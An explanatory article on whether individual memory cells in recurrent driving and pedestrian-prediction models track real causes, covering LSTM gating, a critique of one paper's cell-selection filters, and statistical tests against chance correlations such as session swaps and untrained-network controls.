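# Do memory cells in recurrent driving models track real causes? How the claim is tested

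## Recurrent memory in driving models and two meanings of "causal"

A driving model is a neural network that takes sensor data from a car, mostly camera images, and outputs a steering angle, a planned path, or a forecast of where other road users will go. Some driving models are recurrent, meaning they pass an internal state from each time step to the next, so their output depends on earlier video frames as well as the current one. This hidden state is a list of numbers, one for each unit. In the long short-term memory network (LSTM), the most familiar recurrent design, the units are called cells.

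Researchers who plot these cells against the video sometimes find one whose value rises and falls with something recognisable in the street, such as a pedestrian stopping to look before crossing. They might conclude both that the cell helps produce the model's output and that it tracks a real cause of what happens next in traffic. People use the word "causal" for both claims, but either could be true without the other. The first is about the network and the second is about events in the street, so an experiment on the network may reveal very little about whether the second is true.

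### Why one frame is not enough

A single image doesn't show what is hidden behind other objects, so a model without memory loses track of a pedestrian who walks behind a van. In *BeyondSight*, Papais, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often road users are hidden in nuScenes, a public set of 1,000 recorded drives of about 20 seconds each. At any given moment, roughly 30% of the road users return no lidar or radar signal, and many of those are close to the car.

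A driving model can have a memory and still fail to detect hidden road users. SparseDrive, the planner that Papais and colleagues built on, carries object data from frame to frame, yet its mean average precision for hidden road users was 0 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding a module that carries each road user's estimated state forward left the score at 0 when the training labels covered only visible road users. With labels for hidden ones, the same module reached 0.126 and the full system reached 0.249. So what a memory holds depends heavily on what training rewarded, which is one reason to inspect its contents.

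A still image also lacks motion, so a photograph of a cyclist at a junction hardly shows whether she is riding at 5 km/h or 25. *OnlineBEV* (Koh, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared a detector that uses one frame with a version that carries a single map of features forward in time. The average error in estimated velocity fell from 0.758 to 0.296 metres per second, with almost no extra computation. Another method, which stores past frames and merges them together, needed 17 frames to do about as well.

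Intention is harder, because no sensor measures it. Models infer it from a short sequence of posture and movement. *TrajFusionNet+* (2026) takes 16 frames, about half a second, and predicts whether the pedestrian will cross one to two seconds later. The network need not be recurrent. *TrajFusionNet+* uses a Transformer, and *Predicting Road Crossing Behaviour using Pose Detection and Sequence Modelling* (Dasgupta, Saha and colleagues, 2025) compared three networks on sequences of body poses and found that the fastest was a convolutional network with no hidden state.

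The benefit of memory for planning is less clear than the examples suggest. In *LADY*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2025) argue that most planners wrongly rely on the latest frame alone, and they report results on NAVSIM, a planning benchmark scored out of 100. Giving several frames to an existing planner, DiffusionDrive, raised its score from 88.1 to 89.3, and their own multi-frame model reached 90.9. But the highest score in their table, 91.7, belongs to iPad, a planner that uses one frame. On this benchmark, at least, memory adds about a point, and other design choices can matter more.

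### The LSTM update

The plainest recurrent network computes its new hidden state from a weighted sum of the old hidden state and the new input, squashed by a fixed function. It overwrites every unit at every step, and it is hard to train over long stretches because the training signal tends to shrink as it passes back through many steps. The LSTM adds a separate store, the cell state $c$, and regulates it with gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1. In the form that Zong, Bierly and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy, Memory Efficiency and Generalization*, give:

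$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t$$

$$h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

The new cell state is the forget gate $f_t$ times the old state, plus the input gate $i_t$ times a candidate value $\tilde{c}_t$. The output $h_t$ is the output gate $o_t$ times the tanh of the cell state, where tanh squashes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The symbol $\odot$ means that the multiplication goes cell by cell. Each gate is itself a small computation on the previous output and the new input $x_t$, for instance

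$$f_t = \sigma(W_f[h_{t-1}, x_t] + b_f)$$

with learned weights $W_f$ and $b_f$, and a function $\sigma$ that squashes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. A sum of 2.94 gives a gate of 0.95. The input and output gates have the same form with their own weights; the candidate uses tanh in place of $\sigma$.

Here is one cell over three frames, starting from an empty store. The gate and candidate values are made up.

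| Frame | In view | Forget | Input | Candidate | Output gate | Cell state $c$ | Output $h$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pedestrian at the kerb | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.31 |
| 2 | Van hides the pedestrian | 0.95 | 0.05 | −0.40 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| 3 | Pedestrian walks away | 0.10 | 0.80 | −0.50 | 0.90 | −0.33 | −0.29 |

In frame 1 the old state is zero, so the cell state is 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72 and the output is 0.50 × tanh(0.72) = 0.31. In frame 2 the forget gate is nearly open and the input gate nearly shut, so the van has almost no effect on the cell state, which becomes 0.95 × 0.72 + 0.05 × (−0.40) = 0.66. In frame 3 the gates reverse, which erases most of the old content and gives a cell state of 0.10 × 0.66 + 0.80 × (−0.50) = −0.33.

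The output rises between frames 1 and 2 although the stored value falls slightly, because the output gate has opened. A plot of $h$ would therefore show the cell becoming more active as the pedestrian disappears, while a plot of $c$ would show it nearly steady. How long the stored value lasts also depends on the frame rate. A forget gate fixed at 0.95 halves the value in about 13.5 frames, which is under half a second at 30 frames per second and nearly seven seconds at the two frames per second of the nuScenes annotations.

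The cells' stored values do not mix directly, but they influence one another through the gates. Every gate receives the whole previous output, so each cell can influence all the others one frame later. This applies to all 512 cells in the network that Roshdi, Petzold and colleagues (2024), in *On the Road to Clarity*, used to predict what a pedestrian at a crossing will see next. A cell can therefore affect the model's output either directly, through the layer that reads the hidden state, or indirectly, through the gates of other cells. This makes it harder to study cells individually. Hasani, Amini and colleagues (2018), in *Response Characterization for Auditing Cell Dynamics in Long Short-term Memory Networks*, isolated individual cells from trained networks and fed each one two simple test signals, a sudden step and a sine wave. The results show how quickly and how strongly each cell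 responds, but they are approximate because an isolated cell no longer receives input from the others.

The gated recurrent unit (GRU) is a simpler design that merges the forget and input gates into one update gate and drops the separate store. Some evidence from outside driving suggests that such gates behave during occlusion roughly as in the worked example. *LVMT* (2026), a system for outlining objects in ordinary video, uses a GRU to carry a description of each object forward. Across 166 occlusions, the GRU kept more of its old state while the object was hidden, and the gate drifted back towards its earlier level as the object reappeared.

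### Recurrent memory in current driving systems

Recurrent memory is used in several parts of a driving system. Lemmel, Resch and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving via Real-Time Recurrent RL*, ran recurrent controllers for lane keeping on a 1:10-scale car that follows a taped line with an event camera, a sensor that registers changes in brightness. The controllers' units obey differential equations, as do those of liquid time-constant networks and the small neural circuit policies built from them. *Recent Advances in Multi-Agent Human Trajectory Prediction* (2025) calls LSTMs and GRUs the de facto standards among recurrent networks for predicting where people will walk. The detector of Koh and colleagues uses recurrence to fuse camera frames, and *Not All History Helps* (2026) describes planners that run an LSTM over the plans from the previous cycle. Many recent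 systems instead use attention, in which the network stores features from a number of past frames and computes a weighted average over them for the current frame. A system that does only this has no cell whose value evolves from frame to frame, so findings about single cells apply to only part of the field. Some forms of attention can also be recurrent, however. The model of Huang and colleagues uses one that needs less computation, processing ten frames in parallel during training but updating a hidden state of fixed size one frame at a time when driving.

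Stored history can also do harm. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MomADv2*, point out that when the navigation command changes from straight on to left, plans stored under the old command mislead the planner. Their system retrieves a stored plan only if it comes from a continuous stretch of video under the same command. This restriction, together with a step that corrects the planned path, cut the average collision rate over six-second plans by 15.6% compared with the system's predecessor. *RCT-AD* (2026) warns that a frame degraded by blur or bad light can keep affecting later plans once it is in memory.

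Researchers test such systems in two ways. An open-loop test scores the model's outputs on recorded data, so the outputs don't affect which frame comes next. In a closed-loop test, the outputs move the car, in a simulator or on the ground, and so determine what the model receives next. Small errors can then compound. When Lemmel and colleagues added a constant 0.1 radian to the steering of their scale car, the reward of one controller fell from 1,901 on the last normal lap to −4,854 on the first full lap with the offset. An open-loop test would have recorded only a constant error of 0.1 radian. The difference matters for models with memory because, in closed loop, a change to a memory cell alters the steering, which alters the next image, which changes the memory again.

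The labels are not always reliable. Huang and colleagues list NAVSIM as an open-loop benchmark, while Song and colleagues list it as closed-loop. The first version of NAVSIM, which Huang and colleagues used, scores a planned path without rendering new camera images along it, so it is open-loop in the sense used here.

### Three claims about one cell

Take an invented case. A recurrent planner has a cell that is active, across a set of recorded drives, when a pedestrian stops at the kerb. Someone who reports this cell might be claiming any of the following:

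- Correlation: the cell's activity goes up and down with the feature.
- Causal role: changing the cell, and nothing else, changes the model's output.
- Scene cause: the feature that the cell tracks really produces later events in the traffic, such as the pedestrian stepping out.

The correlation can hold even when the cell has no causal role. The layer that turns the hidden state into a planned path multiplies each cell by a weight, and the weight on the kerb cell may be close to zero. If the other cells' gates also give it weights near zero, the cell has almost no effect on the plan, and setting it to zero leaves the planned speed at 4 metres per second. This can happen because information about the pedestrian reaches many cells, and the planned path may depend on others.

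Now suppose the weight is large, and setting the cell to zero raises the planned speed from 4 to 7 metres per second. The cell has a causal role, but we still don't know what it tracks. Many cities lay pale studded paving at the kerb where people cross, and the cell may respond to the paving. Say a pedestrian stops in 100 of 200 clips, and the paving is visible in 90 of those 100 and in 10 of the others. The activity of a cell that responds only to paving would match the presence of a stopped pedestrian in 180 of the 200 clips, a correlation of 0.8. But the paving doesn't make anyone step into the road. If workmen replaced it with plain slabs, the cell would stop responding and the planned speed would rise, while sighted pedestrians would cross as before.

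The paving here is a confound, a second feature that varies with the one of interest and makes their effects hard to separate. In this example, 20 clips make it just possible to separate them: ten show a waiting pedestrian and a plain kerb, and ten show paving and nobody there. Real datasets can lack such clips. PIE, one of the two datasets that *TrajFusionNet+* uses, consists entirely of drives in clear weather in Toronto, so tests on it would not reveal that a cell only works in clear weather.

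Suppose, finally, that the awkward clips show that the cell does track the pedestrian stopping at the kerb. Whether stopping is a scene cause depends on the effect in question. People often stop there because they mean to cross and a car is coming, and that intention leads to both the stop and the later step into the road. The stop may therefore be a symptom of the intention rather than a cause of the crossing. Someone who stops at the same spot to wait for a taxi does not step out. But the stop is a cause if the effect is a jogger swerving round the person standing there. Tracking a genuine scene cause also doesn't establish that a cell has a causal role in the model, and a cell can have a large causal role while tracking nothing that anyone has a word for.

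Causation, unlike correlation, is defined here in terms of interventions. In *Causality* (2000), Judea Pearl defines intervening on a variable as setting its value from outside, overriding whatever normally determines it and leaving every other mechanism unchanged. In *Making Things Happen* (2003), James Woodward adds that the intervention may affect the outcome only through that variable and must be independent of the outcome's other causes. The variable is a cause of the outcome if some such intervention on it would change the outcome.

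To test for a causal role, anyone who has the network's code can overwrite the cell, run the model again with everything else held fixed, and see whether the planned path changes. Testing for a scene cause requires an intervention in the street or in a simulator, where Woodward's conditions are harder to meet. For example, an actor told to stop at the kerb may also turn to look at the car, and an approaching driver may then be reacting to the look. Recorded drives contain neither kind of intervention, so without further assumptions about what else was varying, a match between the cell and the street supports only a correlation.

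## Finding cells whose activity matches events on the road

The usual way to find a readable memory cell is to record every cell while the network runs, plot each one against the input and look for a match. In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* (2015), Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei did this with LSTMs that predict the next character of a text. They trained the networks on *War and Peace* and on the source code of the Linux kernel, then coloured each character by the value of one cell. One cell acted as a line-length counter, starting high on each new line and decaying until the line ended. Others switched on inside quotation marks, comments or the brackets after an "if". A quotation cell kept track of a passage of about 230 characters, although training passed the error signal back through only 100 characters.

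Such labels are easy to check in text. A quotation begins and ends at an exact character, and quotations in a novel vary in length and position, so a cell that merely counted characters would soon stop matching them. But Karpathy and colleagues showed only correlations, since they did not remove or overwrite the cells.

Andrej Karpathy later led the vision team for Tesla's Autopilot. At *Tesla AI Day 2021*, a company presentation, he showed a recurrent network whose hidden state forms a two-dimensional grid laid over the road. As the car moves, the network updates only the grid points that are nearby and in view. Each point stores several numbers, called channels, and Karpathy played a video of individual channels that he described as keeping track of the road's centres, edges, lines and surface. He gave no figures for how closely the channels matched these features or how many other channels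 had no clear meaning. The match is also less surprising because the network was trained to output road boundaries and centres, which rewarded it for storing them.

### A model of what a pedestrian will see

Roshdi and colleagues describe a cell search in more detail. They examined a world model, which is a network that learns to predict its next observation. Petzold, Wahby and colleagues (2022) built the model and described it in *If you could see me through my eyes*. It predicts one simulated pedestrian's next view and does not steer a car. It is eventually meant to help warn drivers or automated cars when someone is about to do something dangerous.

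At each step, the driving simulator CARLA produces the pedestrian's view as an image of 45 by 85 pixels, in which every pixel has one of 24 labels, such as "pedestrian crossing". A variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images, reduces the image to 50 numbers. The LSTM receives those 50 numbers and three more that describe the pedestrian's action: a movement flag (1 for walking, 0 for standing), the angle of the body, and the angle of the head relative to the body. It uses these inputs and its 512 memory cells to predict the 50 numbers for the next image.

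The network receives the pedestrian's movement and head angle as inputs. A cell that follows the head angle may just be passing on the current input, which requires neither memory nor vision. A driving model would normally have to infer the movement and head angle from its camera.

Roshdi and colleagues recorded the cells during a single crossing of 400 frames, which lasts 24 seconds at the 60-millisecond step that Petzold and colleagues used. They describe the run as follows:

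| Frames | Movement flag | Body angle | Head angle | Scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–80 | 1 | 180° | 0° | Walks along the pavement |
| 81–118 | 0 | 180° to 270° | 0° to −48.63° | Stands, turns right, looks to the street |
| 119–135 | 0 | 270° | −48.63° to −0.66° | Stands, turns head to the crossing |
| 136–158 | 0 | 270° | −0.66° | Stands, looks at the crossing |
| 159–233 | 1 | 270° | −0.66° to 85.54° | Crosses, looks to the street |
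| 234–337 | 1 | 270° | 85.54° to 0.24° | Crosses, looks along the crossing |
| 338–377 | 0 | 270° to 180° | 0.24° | Stands, turns left, looks at the pavement |
| 378–399 | 1 | 180° | 0.24° | Walks along the pavement |

### Two filters for picking out cells

To sort the 512 curves, Roshdi and colleagues first passed each cell's value through the sigmoid, the same function $\sigma$ that the gates use, and took a value near 1 to mean that the cell passes its contents to the output. It is unclear whether they plotted the LSTM's output $h$ or the cell state $c$. Since $h$ always lies between −1 and 1, its sigmoid lies between 0.27 and 0.73, so a curve that comes close to 1 would have to show $c$. In either case, how much of its contents a cell passes on depends on the output gate, which neither curve shows separately.

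Their first filter looks for cells that are active during a chosen interval and quiet otherwise:

$$\kappa = \arg\min_c \; KL\big(h_c \,\|\, \theta(t-r_1)-\theta(t-r_2)\big)$$

$h_c$ is the curve of cell $c$ over the whole run. The step function $\theta$ is 0 for negative numbers and 1 for positive ones, so the difference between the two steps is a square pulse that equals 1 between frames $r_1$ and $r_2$ and 0 elsewhere. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $KL(P\|Q)=\sum_t P(t)\log\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$, measures how far distribution $P$ is from distribution $Q$, and $\arg\min$ returns the cell with the smallest divergence.

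The pulse is 0 outside the interval, so the divergence becomes infinite if a cell has any activity there. Software commonly replaces the zeros with a tiny number to avoid this, and Roshdi and colleagues presumably did the same. The filter then penalises activity outside the interval very heavily. For example, if each curve is scaled to sum to 1 and the tiny number is $10^{-7}$, an ideal cell that is active only in frames 80 to 158 has a divergence of 0 from a pulse over those frames. An ideal cell that is equally active in those frames and in the later stop, frames 338 to 377, has a divergence of 3.5. A search with this pulse therefore favours cells that respond only to the stop before the crossing over cells that respond to standing still in general.

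Researchers also have to choose the interval. For the cell they discuss most, Roshdi and colleagues used a pulse from frame 80 to frame 159, which covers the stop before the crossing. They do not report how many other intervals they tried, and the more they tried, the more likely they were to find a good match by chance.

The second filter looks for cells that change when the pedestrian's action changes:

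$$\mu = \arg\min_c \; S_c(\nabla h_c, \nabla a)$$

Here $\nabla$ is the change from one frame to the next, $a$ is the action, and $S_c$ is the cosine similarity, defined for two series $u$ and $v$ as $u\cdot v/(\|u\|\,\|v\|)$. It is 1 when the two series of changes are proportional, 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when they are proportional with opposite signs.

As printed, the formula minimises this similarity, so it would select the cell whose changes most strongly oppose those of the action. A cell that copied the head angle exactly would come last. This is probably a mistake. Elsewhere in the paper, Roshdi and colleagues compare image filters by minimising a correlation distance, which is 1 minus a similarity. If $S_c$ is a distance of that kind, the formula selects the closest match.

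But the corrected formula would still miss some of the most interesting cells. The movement flag falls from 1 to 0 when the pedestrian stops, so a cell that switches on at every stop always changes in the opposite direction. Its similarity of −1 would put it last. Ranking the cells by the absolute value of their similarity would solve this. The filter also gives low scores to cells that respond gradually. The movement flag changes only four times in the run, each time within a single frame, and a cell that followed it but took ten frames to switch would have a similarity of only 0.32.

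### The 82 readable cells

In the last stage, which relied on judgement by eye, Roshdi and colleagues counted a cell as interpretable if a person could relate its curve to events in the scene and to the pedestrian's actions. Of the 512 cells, 82 (16%) qualified. They observed that cells with noisy curves tended to be uninterpretable, while interpretable cells tended to be active only at certain intervals. They do not report how many people judged the curves or how far the judges agreed. When the pedestrian does one thing after another, a smooth curve with a single bump will usually coincide with some action or event, so the standard probably favours cells with smooth curves, whatever they track.

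A numerical score would make the judgement easier to repeat but would not remove the difficulty. *Evaluating Physical Consistency and Plausibility in Generative Scenario Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports scores for a small recurrent world model with a hidden state of 32 numbers. The method, called probing, predicts known properties of a trajectory from the whole hidden state, and the score, $R^2$, is the share of the variation in a property that the prediction explains. At step 10 of 100, the score was 0.98 for the starting speed and 0.79 for the final speed. The final speed was still about 90 steps away, so the hidden state could only have contained something correlated with it, most likely the speed so far.

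Roshdi and colleagues describe two cells in detail. Cell 134, which the pulse filter picked out, is active in frames 80 to 159. They think it registers the pedestrian's "stop and scan" behaviour before crossing and effectively acts as a movement detector. Cell 100 follows the angle of the head. They found no interpretable cell that reacted to changes in the movement flag or the angle of the body.

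That last result casts some doubt on whether cell 134 detects movement, since a movement detector should respond to changes in the movement flag. The second filter may not have selected the cell because the cell switches on when the flag falls. Or perhaps the cell tracks something else that happens at about the same time.

The description of cell 100 is also ambiguous. Roshdi and colleagues say its value is high when the normalised head angle is high, and that this happens when the pedestrian looks sideways towards the street and passing cars. But the pedestrian looks at the street twice, with the head at about −49° near frame 118 and at about 86° near frame 233. A cell that follows the signed angle should be at its lowest near frame 118, while a cell that responds to the pedestrian looking at the street should be high both times. Roshdi and colleagues do not say whether the normalisation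 kept the sign, which determines which description fits.

They also conclude that cells track the presence of cars. The only evidence for this in their text is cell 100, whose activity is high when the pedestrian looks toward the cars. Petzold and colleagues had found that when the model ran on its own predictions with randomness turned off, it generated scenes with no vehicles and no other pedestrians. An empty road may just have been the most likely prediction, but the result is a reason to ask for separate evidence that cells track cars.

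### Is cell 134 a movement detector?

If the label means that the cell is active while the pedestrian moves, it is wrong, because the cell is active during a stop. The more charitable reading is that the cell is active while the pedestrian stands still. The first stop fits both this reading and "stop and scan", because the pedestrian stops, turns, looks to the street and waits to cross, all within 4.7 seconds. The run contains one other stop, in frames 338 to 377, after the pedestrian has reached the far side. During that stop, the body turns but the head stays still relative to it, and the pedestrian doesn't cross afterwards.

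Here is when the cell should be active under five possible labels:

| What the cell registers | 81–118 | 119–135 | 136–158 | 338–377 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing still | active | active | active | active |
| The view swinging round | active | active | quiet | active |
| Standing while the head turns | active | active | quiet | quiet |
| Waiting to cross | active | active | active | quiet |
| Time since the start of the run | active | active | active | quiet |

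Roshdi and colleagues plot the cell's curve with the movement flag and the head angle, but in the text they report only one active interval, frames 80 to 159. If the cell is active nowhere else, it does not register standing still, because it is inactive during the 40-frame stop at frames 338 to 377. It does not register the swinging view either, and head movement can't explain its activity in frames 136 to 158, when the head is at rest. The remaining candidates are "waiting to cross", "time since the start", and anything the pedestrian sees only from that spot, such as the crossing from the near kerb. If the curve does rise again during the later stop, "standing still" becomes the better label and "stop and scan before crossing" is wrong. Either way, their two labels for the cell can't both be right.

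The training data make it plausible that a cell tracks the time since the start. Petzold and colleagues controlled their pedestrian with a script that switches between behaviours mostly at fixed times. For instance, the head turns left after 3.6 seconds and stays there for 2.4 seconds. The timings differ in the run that Roshdi and colleagues recorded, but a network trained on a thousand episodes of such a script could predict the stop fairly well by counting frames.

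Only one switch in the script depends on traffic. The pedestrian starts to cross when a timer has run out and no approaching car remains in a detection zone that stretches 21 metres along each lane. Researchers can therefore separate waiting from elapsed time without changing the network. If cars delay the pedestrian by another three seconds, a cell that registers waiting should stay active for 50 more frames, while a cell that tracks elapsed time should switch off at its usual frame. Petzold and colleagues varied the number of vehicles from 0 to 20 between episodes, so their data should already contain waits of different lengths.

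The script also shows whether the pedestrian's scanning causes the crossing, which recorded traffic would leave unclear. A separate timed script moves the head, and nothing the pedestrian sees affects when the crossing begins. Scanning therefore does not cause crossing in this simulated street, even if cell 134 tracks the scanning perfectly. Approaching cars are a real scene cause because they delay the crossing.

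### Tests that nobody ran on the cells

Roshdi and colleagues presented the cell search in an eight-page conference paper that also covers three other methods, which may explain why they did not take it further. They report cell curves from only one run and did not check the labels on another. They also did not compare the cells with those of an untrained network, and they give no measure of how well the two cells match their labels.

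They also did not intervene on any cell, such as by setting cell 134 to zero, overwriting it or copying in its value from another moment, so it is unknown whether cell 134 has any causal role in predicting the next image. Their experiments with edited image codes and with maps of which inputs mattered concern the whole network rather than any single cell.

They also don't report gate values, which would help show whether cell 134 is acting as a memory. Karpathy and colleagues examined the gates of their text networks and found several forget gates that were above 0.9 almost all the time, so the cells they control keep their contents for long periods. If the forget gate of cell 134 stays high from frame 81 to frame 158, the cell may be storing the fact that the pedestrian has stopped. If it stays low, the cell is recomputing its value at each step, possibly from the movement flag, which is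 0 in all those frames.

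## How often a match arises by chance

A researcher who compares 512 cells with one event will find some that match, even if none of the cells is related to it. A test that wrongly accepts one unrelated cell in twenty will accept about 26 out of 512. Chance matches also arise because memory cells and traffic events both change slowly, and two slowly changing signals often rise or fall together by accident.

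The statistician Udny Yule called such accidents "nonsense correlations" in 1926. *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience* (Harris, 2020) recounts his example, an apparent link between the death rate and the share of marriages conducted by the Church of England. Individual neurons are just as easy to match with something irrelevant. In a satirical 2021 report, Guido Meijer wrote that 70% of neurons in the mouse brain correlated with cryptocurrency prices, according to The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site.

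### A worked example

Suppose a run lasts 400 frames and the network has 512 cells, all unrelated to the feature of interest. Suppose also that the cells and the feature each have a correlation of 0.95 between one frame and the next. These numbers are invented, but 0.95 is a natural value for a memory cell because a cell whose forget gate stays at 0.95 and whose input is random noise has this correlation.

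Each frame nearly repeats the one before, so 400 such frames contain much less information than 400 independent measurements. To see how much less, call the frame-to-frame correlations of the cell and the feature $a$ and $b$, and scale both curves to mean 0 and variance 1. The correlation over the run is then the average of the products of the two values in each frame. If the curves are unrelated, products that lie $k$ frames apart have a correlation of $(ab)^k$, and over $n$ frames the variance of the average is approximately

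$$\frac{1}{n}\left(1+2\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}(ab)^k\right)=\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{1+ab}{1-ab}$$

Independent frames would give a variance of $1/n$. The run is therefore worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}}=n\,\frac{1-ab}{1+ab}=400\times\frac{0.0975}{1.9025}\approx 20$$

independent frames. The table gives the correlation, positive or negative, that a cell needs in order to pass at the 5% level. The last two rows apply the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of comparisons.

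| How the researcher sets the threshold | Correlation needed | Unrelated cells that pass |
|---|---|---|
| As if 400 frames were independent | 0.10 | about 340 |
| With 20 effective frames | 0.44 | about 26 |
| As if 400 frames were independent, corrected for 512 cells | 0.19 | about 200 |
| With 20 effective frames, corrected for 512 cells | 0.76 | usually none |

About two thirds of the unrelated cells pass the naive threshold in the first row. Correcting for the number of cells doesn't help much unless the researcher also allows for the slow drift. Even the best match is unimpressive, because if the 512 cells are also unrelated to one another, the highest correlation will typically be around 0.65 by chance.

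A longer recording doesn't fix the naive test. With 4,000 frames, the effective sample grows to about 205 and the correct threshold falls to 0.14, but the naive threshold falls to 0.03, so two thirds of the cells still pass it. Trying more features also produces more chance matches. If a researcher tries ten unrelated features and doesn't adjust the correct threshold for the number tried, about 40% of the cells will pass it for at least one feature. When people assign labels by eye, as they did for the 82 readable cells, there is no threshold from which to calculate a chance rate.

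### The dispute over action-value neurons

Neuroscientists have argued about this problem at length. An action value is the reward an animal expects from an action. Many studies had reported neurons in the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, whose firing tracked the value of one action. The evidence was a correlation, over a few hundred trials, between a neuron's firing and values estimated from the animal's choices, both of which tend to change slowly.

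Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, simulated a learner choosing repeatedly between two options whose chances of reward changed between blocks of trials. They then paired the learner's action values with 20,000 simulated neurons whose firing rates drifted at random. The standard test classified 42% of these neurons as action-value neurons, when slightly less than 10% were expected by chance. It also identified 42% of the simulated neurons that did encode an action value, so a high count was no evidence that such neurons existed.

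Real neurons gave similar results. When Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein paired recordings from unrelated experiments with the simulated values, the test found a match in 36% of 89 neurons from a monkey's motor cortex and 23% of 39 neurons from the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats. Doubling the number of blocks did not reduce these false matches.

The remedy was to compare each neuron's activity with the action values from its own session and with those from other sessions. A real action-value neuron should match its own session best. With this test, randomly drifting neurons were mistaken for action-value neurons only at the chance rate. In recordings from the rat basal ganglia, the group of structures that includes the striatum, the test cut the share of apparent action-value neurons from 32% to 3.6%. But it also detected fewer of the simulated action-value neurons, 29% instead of 42%.

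Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021) replied in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values* with recordings from 27 rats over 383 sessions. Swapping sessions reduced their count of action-value neurons too, but the share stayed above chance in several areas, including the striatum and the hippocampus. They also argued that swapping could be too strict. The better option in their task changed sides at the start of every block of about 40 trials, so the action values in two different sessions tended to rise and fall together or in opposite directions. A real action-value neuron could therefore match the values from the wrong session nearly as well as those from its own.

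Shin and colleagues preferred methods that scramble the timing of a neuron's signal while keeping its mix of fast and slow fluctuations. In their simulations, these methods gave about 5% false positives, which is the intended rate. Harris had found that one of them, phase randomisation, produced far too many. The results probably differ because the simulated neurons drifted differently. In Shin and colleagues' simulations, activity had a correlation of 0.8 from one trial to the next, which halves in about three trials, whereas Harris's neurons drifted over much of a session. A false-positive rate measured on one kind of drift may not hold for another. The session swap needs no model of the drift, so the neurons that passed it are the strongest evidence in the reply.

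### Swapping and shifting the data

The same swap works for a memory cell, given several runs of the network:

1. Record the cell and the feature in every run.
2. Calculate how well they match within each run, and add up the scores.
3. Pair each run's cell curve with the feature from another run, and add up the scores again.
4. Repeat this for many pairings, and count how often the wrong pairings match at least as well as the right ones.

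Five runs give 120 possible pairings, which Harris treats as the minimum. The swap rules out matches caused by accidental drift or by anything that follows the same timing in every run, such as a cell that counts frames. But if the pedestrian stops at the same frame each time, the swap will also reject a cell that really registers stopping. This is a real risk with Petzold and colleagues' pedestrian script, which has mostly fixed timings.

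In a simulator, the researcher can choose the timings at random and then use a test that Harris calls the pseudosession method. The researcher generates many alternative timetables by the same random rule and checks whether the cell matches the real timetable better than it matches the alternatives. Harris considers this the most reliable of the methods he compared, and it needs only one run. The method is harder to use in closed loop, where the car's actions affect what happens next. *Conditional Randomization Tests for Behavioral and Neural Time Series* (Harris and Miller, 2023) gives an exact test for experiments in which the stimuli depend on the subject's earlier actions.

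When only one recording is available, the best remaining option is to shift one curve in time. For a run of 400 frames, a researcher could compare the middle 200 frames of the feature with the cell's curve over the same frames, then repeat the comparison with the curve shifted one frame at a time, up to 100 frames in either direction. In the conservative version of Harris's test, the match is significant at the 5% level only if at most four of the 200 shifted positions match at least as well as the unshifted one. A cell that responds three frames late would probably fail, because several small shifts would improve its match.

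This test protects against drift only if one of the two signals is stationary, meaning that its statistical behaviour doesn't depend on the time since the start of the run. The signal from a pedestrian who always walks up, stops, crosses and walks away isn't stationary, and neither is the signal from a cell that counts frames. Wrapping the end of the curve round to the beginning would avoid discarding data, but it usually creates an artificial jump at the join. The jump makes the shifted curves match worse than they should, and Harris found many more false positives as a result.

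### New runs and labels fixed in advance

Holding back part of a recording for testing, a standard safeguard in machine learning, works badly on slow signals. Harris trained a predictor on 90% of the trials in a simulated session and tested it on the remaining 10%, using neurons that had nothing to do with the behaviour. When he picked the test trials at random, the neurons appeared to improve the prediction in every simulation. When he held back continuous blocks, they still appeared to help in 54% of simulations for a behaviour that switched between two states and in 92% for one that drifted.

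A held-out test for a memory cell therefore needs a separate run, preferably with events in a different order and at different times. In the worked example, about 26 unrelated cells pass the correct threshold in the first run. Only one or two of them would pass again in an independent second run, and requiring the correlation to have the same sign would halve that number. More than 200 cells would still pass the naive threshold.

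The researcher should also write down the label before looking at the new run. The label should be specific enough to be proved wrong, such as "active whenever the pedestrian stands still, and quiet otherwise", because a vague label like "something to do with stopping" can fit almost any curve. Fixing both the cell and the label leaves a single comparison, so the threshold in the worked example is 0.44 instead of 0.76. If the researcher adjusts the label after seeing the new curve, that is a new search, and the adjusted label needs to be checked on another run.

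### Untrained and retrained networks

A match that survives all this may still have nothing to do with training. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparent responses to the people's emotions because they had not corrected for multiple comparisons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar experiment on BERT, a language model, with random weights. Across 300 sentences from film reviews, some of its activity still correlated with whether the review was positive or negative. Correcting for the number of comparisons removes that correlation, but it would not reveal the problem when an effect is well above chance yet no larger than in an untrained network.

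One reason is that an untrained recurrent network still mixes its inputs and carries traces of them forward. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber built a controller for CarRacing, a game in which a car follows a track, and gave it a compressed version of the current image and the hidden state of a recurrent network. It scored 906 with the recurrent network and 632 without it. In a reproduction described in the blog post *world models*, the controller scored 860 with a trained recurrent network and 870 with one whose random weights were never trained, with a spread of 120 in each case. The post's explanation is that even a random recurrent network retains some information about the car's movement.

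For this control, a researcher builds several networks of the same design with random weights, runs them on the same drives, and repeats the whole search on each. If these networks contain as many matching cells as the trained network, and the matches are as close, training probably did not create the match. The check is especially important for Cell 100 in the network of Roshdi and colleagues, because that cell follows one of the network's inputs, and some cells in an untrained version would probably do the same. A cell that fails the check could still have a causal role. In the racing game, the controller learned to use a hidden state that training had not shaped.

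*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests comparing a network's activity with a randomly rotated version of it, in which each new "cell" is a mixture of the old ones. If the mixtures match the feature as well as the original cells do, the information is present in the network, but the single cell is not special.

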